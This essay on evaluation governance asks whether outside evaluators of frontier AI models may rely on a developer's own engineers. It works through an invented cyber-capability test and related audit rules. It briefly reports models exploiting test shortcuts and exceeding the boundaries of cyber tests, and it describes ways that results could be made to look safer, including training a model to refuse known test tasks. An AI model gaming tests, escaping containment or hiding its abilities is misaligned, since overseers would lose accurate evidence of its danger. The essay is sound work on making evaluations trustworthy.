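The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code that AI developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission considers the chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code must have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The company is exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

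The chapter's definition of an independent evaluator rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator who needs the developer's engineers to finish the tests might count as operationally dependent. But everyone who tests an unreleased model relies on the developer for access, so "operational dependence" cannot cover all practical reliance, and the definition does not specify which reliance counts.

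Developers must also give outside evaluators adequate time, computing power and engineering support. The chapter considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests, twice what METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. The support includes help finding software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A developer could either lend its own engineers or pay for the evaluator to hire some, and the chapter's appendix on evaluations has no rule about which.

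Another provision bars developers from undermining an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A borrowed engineer who runs the tests and keeps the logs is likely to store or analyse this data, so the evaluator would have to give permission and decide what the engineer may keep.

### The proposal by Brundage and colleagues

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which several staff of METR and Apollo Research contributed. They want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They consider a developer's internal audit function too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. This leaves open whether an outside auditor could direct a few of the developer's internal auditors.

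Brundage and colleagues come closest to direct assistance when they suggest that people who recently left a developer could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such tie. Few people have the technical skills that these audits need, and a long waiting period for recent employees might exclude too many of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lead auditor might become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and think that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help.

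Under this suggestion, as under ISA 610, people of doubtful independence do narrow tasks and someone else is responsible for the conclusion. But a former employee no longer has a manager or a pay review at the developer to worry about. The proposal's sections on auditors' independence and methods contain no similar exception for current employees, and inferring one would be a large step.

### The Illinois audit law

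Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third-party auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls it the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit, although members of Congress are considering a draft that also covers independent audits. New York initially passed a similar requirement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in New York's law or California's.

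Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The law's audit provisions do not mention using the developer's staff. They require audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that American accountants usually apply to the AICPA's rules. Those rules allow direct assistance only from internal auditors and only in audits of financial statements, so the phrase is weak grounds for borrowing the developer's engineers.

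The auditor's report must list the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest. A borrowed engineer would presumably appear on the list, with her job at the developer given as a conflict. The law may therefore require disclosure of borrowed staff even though it does not address the practice directly. But the developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, among other things, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

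The audit might also involve no model testing, since it examines the developer's compliance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives third-party evaluators guidance on testing. It has no section on independence, and it leaves tests of AI agents to other documents.

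### An invented case: 200 tasks on an unreleased model

Halden is a fictional AI developer, and Okafor leads a team at a fictional outside evaluator. She wants to know whether Halden's unreleased model can break into a small company's computer network without human help. Under Halden's safety policy, a model with this ability has crossed a danger threshold, and the company must add safeguards before releasing it.

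Okafor has written 200 tasks. In each one, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps to try to retrieve a hidden file from a sealed copy of an office network. She needs the version of the model without safeguards, but Halden will not let that version leave its own computers. Halden offers to lend her two engineers, Reyes and Tan, to run the tasks there.

Under ISA 610, Okafor would first have to check whether Reyes and Tan are internal auditors, and they are not. If the standard's other rules were applied anyway, the engineers could do only work that needs limited judgment, because the risk of a serious error is high.

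| Work | Could Reyes and Tan do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running Okafor's fixed script | Yes | The script leaves them almost no choices |
| Keeping complete logs | Yes | Okafor can check the logs against the original files |
| Restarting a run after a fault | Only under a written rule | Some faults are hard to distinguish from failures by the model |
| Choosing how to draw out the model's abilities | No | The choice can change the result greatly |
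| Discarding runs | No | Selective discarding can hide successes |
| Grading unclear results | No | Two honest graders may disagree |
| Deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold | No | This is the evaluator's conclusion |

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, involves choosing its instructions, its tools and how long it may work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. If Reyes chose the budget, she could make the model look safer by stopping each run early, without recording anything false.

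Okafor would have similar opportunities when deciding which runs to discard. Suppose the model retrieves the file in 90 runs and fails in 80, while the other 30 end early because of faults in the test computers. The success rate is 45% if she counts those 30 as failures and 53% if she discards them.

She also has to decide which successes count. In 12 of the 90, the model found the file through a mistake in the test, without breaking into the network. Counting those 12 as failures lowers the two rates to 39% and 46%. All four figures come from the same logs, so an engineer who wanted a low number could get one by making whichever choice lowers the rate each time.

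The effect can be larger in real evaluations. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts. METR made that decision itself. If OpenAI's employees had made it, readers would have had good reason to question the lower figure, even if the employees had followed the same rule.

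Okafor can't fully settle whether Halden's model has crossed the threshold from a percentage alone, either. She has to consider whether her office networks are realistic, whether a human attacker would fill the gaps in the model's abilities, and whether the model would have done better with more time. Her judgment corresponds to Marsh's decision about Tarn's bad-debt provision, which ISA 610 reserves for the external auditor.

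Written rules can limit how much judgment the engineers have to use. For example, Okafor could tell them to restart a run only if the connection fails before the model takes its first step, and to bring her every other fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. Such a record would help Okafor see whether the problems the engineers reported kept leading to changes that favoured Halden.

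She would also have to protect the tasks. If Reyes showed them to colleagues, Halden could train the model to refuse those tasks without making it safer in general. Brundage and colleagues want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on test materials without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding marked data to the tests, so that evaluators can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Okafor could also encrypt the tasks until the script runs, though Reyes and Tan might still see them on the screen.

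An evaluation that left the important choices to Reyes and Tan would lose much of its purpose. Developers apparently agree, since the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists independence of method among the possible benefits of outside assessments.

### Concerns that carry over from auditing

Reyes and Tan depend on Halden much as Craig depends on Tarn Supplies. Halden pays them and decides whether to promote them, and would still do both after promising in writing not to interfere with their work for Okafor. A result above the threshold could delay a product that their colleagues have spent a year building.

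The self-review threat could be even greater than at Tarn. If Tan helped to build the model's software tools, the tasks would test his own work. If Reyes ran Halden's internal break-in tests last month and told managers that the model was below the threshold, a higher score now would suggest she had made a mistake. ISA 610 bans internal auditors from retesting work that internal audit has reported on, so by analogy Okafor should reject Reyes even for running the script.

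In AI evaluations, the main pressure to use borrowed staff is likely to come from deadlines rather than audit fees. METR's work for Anthropic's system cards was unpaid, so lending engineers would not have saved Anthropic money, but it might have helped finish the tests before a release date. A developer in a hurry could offer staff when it would be better to give the evaluator two more weeks. The evaluator might accept because refusing would mean testing less.

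The FRC's and the AUASB's concern about appearance also applies to borrowed lab staff. People who read that outsiders tested a model will probably assume that the developer's employees did not run the tests. If they later learn about Reyes and Tan, Okafor's careful supervision may not restore their trust.

### Shares in the developer

Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that develop it. Suppose Reyes earns $300,000 a year and has Halden shares worth $2 million. If a delayed release reduced the value of those shares by 5%, she would lose $100,000, a third of her salary.

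Whether these shares are a significant financial interest under ISA 610 depends partly on the guidance's exception for ordinary pay. If Halden gives shares to every engineer at Reyes's grade, it could argue that the exception applies.

This argument is stronger for the shares Reyes receives this year than for the $2 million in shares she has built up. The accumulated shares began as pay, but they are now an investment whose value may depend on the result of the test. The IAASB does not specify when pay in shares stops being pay. The exception makes sense because every employee receives a salary, so counting salaries would disqualify everyone. Excluding people with large shareholdings would still leave some employees eligible.

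The better reading is that Reyes has a significant financial interest. Even if the exception applied, Okafor could treat the shares as a threat and reject her. Marsh would probably have refused Craig over shares worth a year's salary, and Reyes's holding is worth nearly seven times her annual salary.

Selling the shares would reduce the threat, but many developers are private companies whose shares are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while anyone else involved must disclose theirs. They want to keep outside experts who own shares in the pool of auditors. Reyes owns shares and also works for the company, so disclosure would solve less of the problem in her case.

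The Illinois rule on financial interests might not cover Reyes's shares, because it applies to interests between the developer and the auditing organisation, and she is neither. The auditor would presumably have to disclose the shares as a conflict of interest in its report.

### Why engineers are not internal auditors

Reyes and Tan have operational duties, so under ISA 610 they are closer to Tarn's credit controllers than to Craig and Dunn. Halden's own safety testers probably wouldn't count as internal auditors either, because testing models before release is one of the company's controls.

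Some developers may have people who do qualify. Under the EU chapter, a developer should make someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another suitable body that the company manages risk properly. An internal audit function or equivalent should support this person, and other managers should be responsible for research and product development. Someone from that function could run Okafor's fixed script after a short lesson. She might not be able to repair it, but repairs can involve choices that Okafor should make anyway.

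The looser American rules for audits of internal control let the external auditor consider using employees outside internal audit. Okafor could then assess Reyes and Tan individually. Tan might be acceptable if he owned few shares and had only maintained the office network, but Reyes's shares and her earlier tests would count heavily against her.

### The lack of licensing and inspection

ISA 610 leaves external auditors to decide what "significant" and "excessive" mean. Regulators can tolerate this partly because auditors need recognised qualifications and, in many countries, face inspections. AI evaluators have no comparable shared system of qualifications and inspections. Okafor could accept Reyes, check three of the 200 logs and decide that was enough supervision, and an inspector might never examine her file.

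Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit AI auditors and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee them. That body could check whether evaluators supervised borrowed staff properly. The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, but its audit provisions don't create a licence. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

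Until AI evaluators face something like the inspections that auditors face, a rule that depends on the evaluators' judgment will be weaker in AI than in auditing. This favours simple rules that outsiders can check, such as a ban on borrowing lab staff or a duty to name every borrowed employee.

### Repeating the tests

An AI test can be easier to repeat than an audit test because a computer does most of the work. Once the script runs properly, Okafor might be able to rerun all 200 tasks for little more than the cost of computing time, while Marsh's staff need ten minutes for every invoice they recheck.

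But repeating a test on an AI model may not give the same result. According to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from the advocacy group Fathom, the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance. By contrast, an invoice that was 95 days late when checked on Monday will have the same due date when checked on Tuesday. If Reyes reports that the model failed a task and it succeeds when Okafor repeats the test, both of them may be reporting honestly.

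Suppose the model has an even chance of succeeding on each task, and Okafor's staff visit Halden to repeat 50 of them. The original and repeat runs should each have about 25 successes, but even if everyone works honestly, the two counts will differ by ten or more about 6% of the time. Reyes could therefore hide five successes among the 50, and Okafor would probably attribute the gap to chance. Repeating more tasks, or repeating each one several times, would make a small bias easier to detect.

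Reading the original logs is a better way to find individual errors, provided nobody has altered them. The script could send each log straight to Okafor's computers as the model works, before Reyes or Tan could edit it. Software could then search all 200 logs for early stops and missing steps, so Okafor would not have to rely on a sample. She should avoid using a Halden model for this search, because Halden's product would then be helping to check Halden's staff.

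Neither check works without access. If Halden replaces the test version or closes Okafor's account on the tenth day, she cannot repeat a doubtful run on the eleventh. Tarn's invoices, by contrast, would still be on file. A promise to keep the tested version available for several months would make borrowed staff much safer to use, because they would know somebody could repeat their work later.

### Scarce skills and contained tests

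The shortage of qualified outsiders is a stronger argument for borrowing staff in AI than in auditing. Audit firms can train large numbers of people to check invoices, but few outsiders know how to get the best performance from an unreleased model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the surrounding software condensed the model's earlier work while preserving the important details. An outsider who did not know to add this could underestimate how dangerous the model was.

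However, the scarce skill is mostly in elicitation, one of the tasks that borrowed engineers should not control. Running a fixed script requires much less expertise. The borrowed engineers would therefore have to stay out of the decisions where Okafor most needs their skills.

Okafor can avoid part of this problem by asking Reyes which tools suit the model, then deciding herself which to use and testing them against alternatives. OpenAI already gives outside evaluators written guidance on elicitation and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex. A developer's advice can still be biased, but an evaluator who makes the final choice can compare it with advice from elsewhere.

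Some tests also need careful containment. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. The causes included the partners' test configurations and controls as well as the models' growing abilities. A developer could reasonably argue that its own engineers should build and monitor the sealed network the tests run on. Those engineers might not have prevented these incidents, but they could do this job without choosing the tasks or handling the results.

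### The case for a ban

The published rules and proposals include no policy on borrowing current staff, so the three options below are inferences from those documents and from the debate over direct assistance.

Under a ban, Okafor could question Reyes and Tan and ask them to keep the computers working, but she could not have them run her tasks. The rule would be simple to explain and would suit a field without inspectors. It might also have few drawbacks, because most evaluators can already test models through an API, and Anthropic's work with METR has shown that a developer can let outsiders work inside the company. The FRC's argument about appearance also applies, perhaps more strongly, since engineers are further from internal audit than the people the FRC excluded.

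A ban would also push developers to pay for outside capacity instead of lending their own staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in a common fund for independent assessments, with the first contributions coming from the Frontier Model Forum. This argument for funding doesn't imply that evaluators should refuse borrowed staff, but the fund could pay for the engineers they would need under a ban.

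A ban on borrowed staff would cause problems in cases like Halden's, where the developer will not give outsiders the model. Okafor might then have to rely on Halden's internal test results. She would not have chosen the tasks or the budget, and she might never see the logs. CIPFA's objection to the UK ban applies here, since the evidence left to Okafor would also come from the company. A ban would work well only if developers also had to give evaluators their own access.

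### The case for permission with limits

The second policy would adapt ISA 610. Okafor could borrow staff only for fixed procedures, and could not borrow anyone who had built the model, tested it for Halden or acquired a large shareholding. Halden would promise in writing not to interfere. Okafor would receive the logs directly, repeat some of the tasks with her own staff, and make every decision about elicitation, discarded runs and grades.

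These limits would still allow tests that might otherwise not happen, and they address the easiest ways for an engineer to change the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that people with ties to a developer might do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor, although their suggestion covers former employees.

However, independent repetition requires the access Okafor lacked in the first place. If Halden lets her staff use the model to repeat 50 tasks, they could perhaps have run all 200. If it does not, she can only watch Reyes repeat them, which is a weaker check. A short supervised visit may be easier for Halden to allow than two weeks of access, so borrowing could still be useful. But the labour it saves would be modest. If the 200 tasks need 40 hours of attention, and Okafor's team spends eight hours on supervision and ten on repeating 50 of them, they save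 22 hours.

The evaluator would also have to enforce the limits against a company whose cooperation she needs for her next evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe future work or access depends on favourable findings, even when their payment does not. An evaluator who believes this might accept an engineer she should reject.

### The case for permission with disclosure

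A third policy would let evaluators borrow staff without restricting their tasks, as long as the evaluators' reports explained the arrangement. Okafor would have to publish how many Halden employees took part, what they did, which teams they came from, whether they held shares and how much of their work she had checked. Readers could then decide how far to trust the result. CIPFA suggested disclosure for sustainability assurance, and the Illinois law already requires auditors to list personnel and conflicts.

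According to UK AISI, the Canadian government's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible, except about sensitive details such as dangerous data. OpenAI wants evaluation standards to cover the claim being tested, the tasks, the model version, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. Its list does not include who ran the test. Adding one line about borrowed staff would take almost no effort and reveal little that a developer has reason to keep secret.

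Disclosure would also show how often evaluators borrow staff. The FRC and the AUASB made their decisions without good figures on direct assistance, and AI regulators could avoid the same problem by collecting the information early.

But disclosure does not make a test more accurate. Most readers cannot see the logs, so learning that Reyes ran the 200 tasks and owns $2 million of shares would not tell them whether a reported success rate of 45% should have been 53%. If every report included the same sentence about help from the developer's staff, readers might stop noticing it. Disclosure would therefore work better alongside limits on what borrowed staff may do than as a replacement for them.
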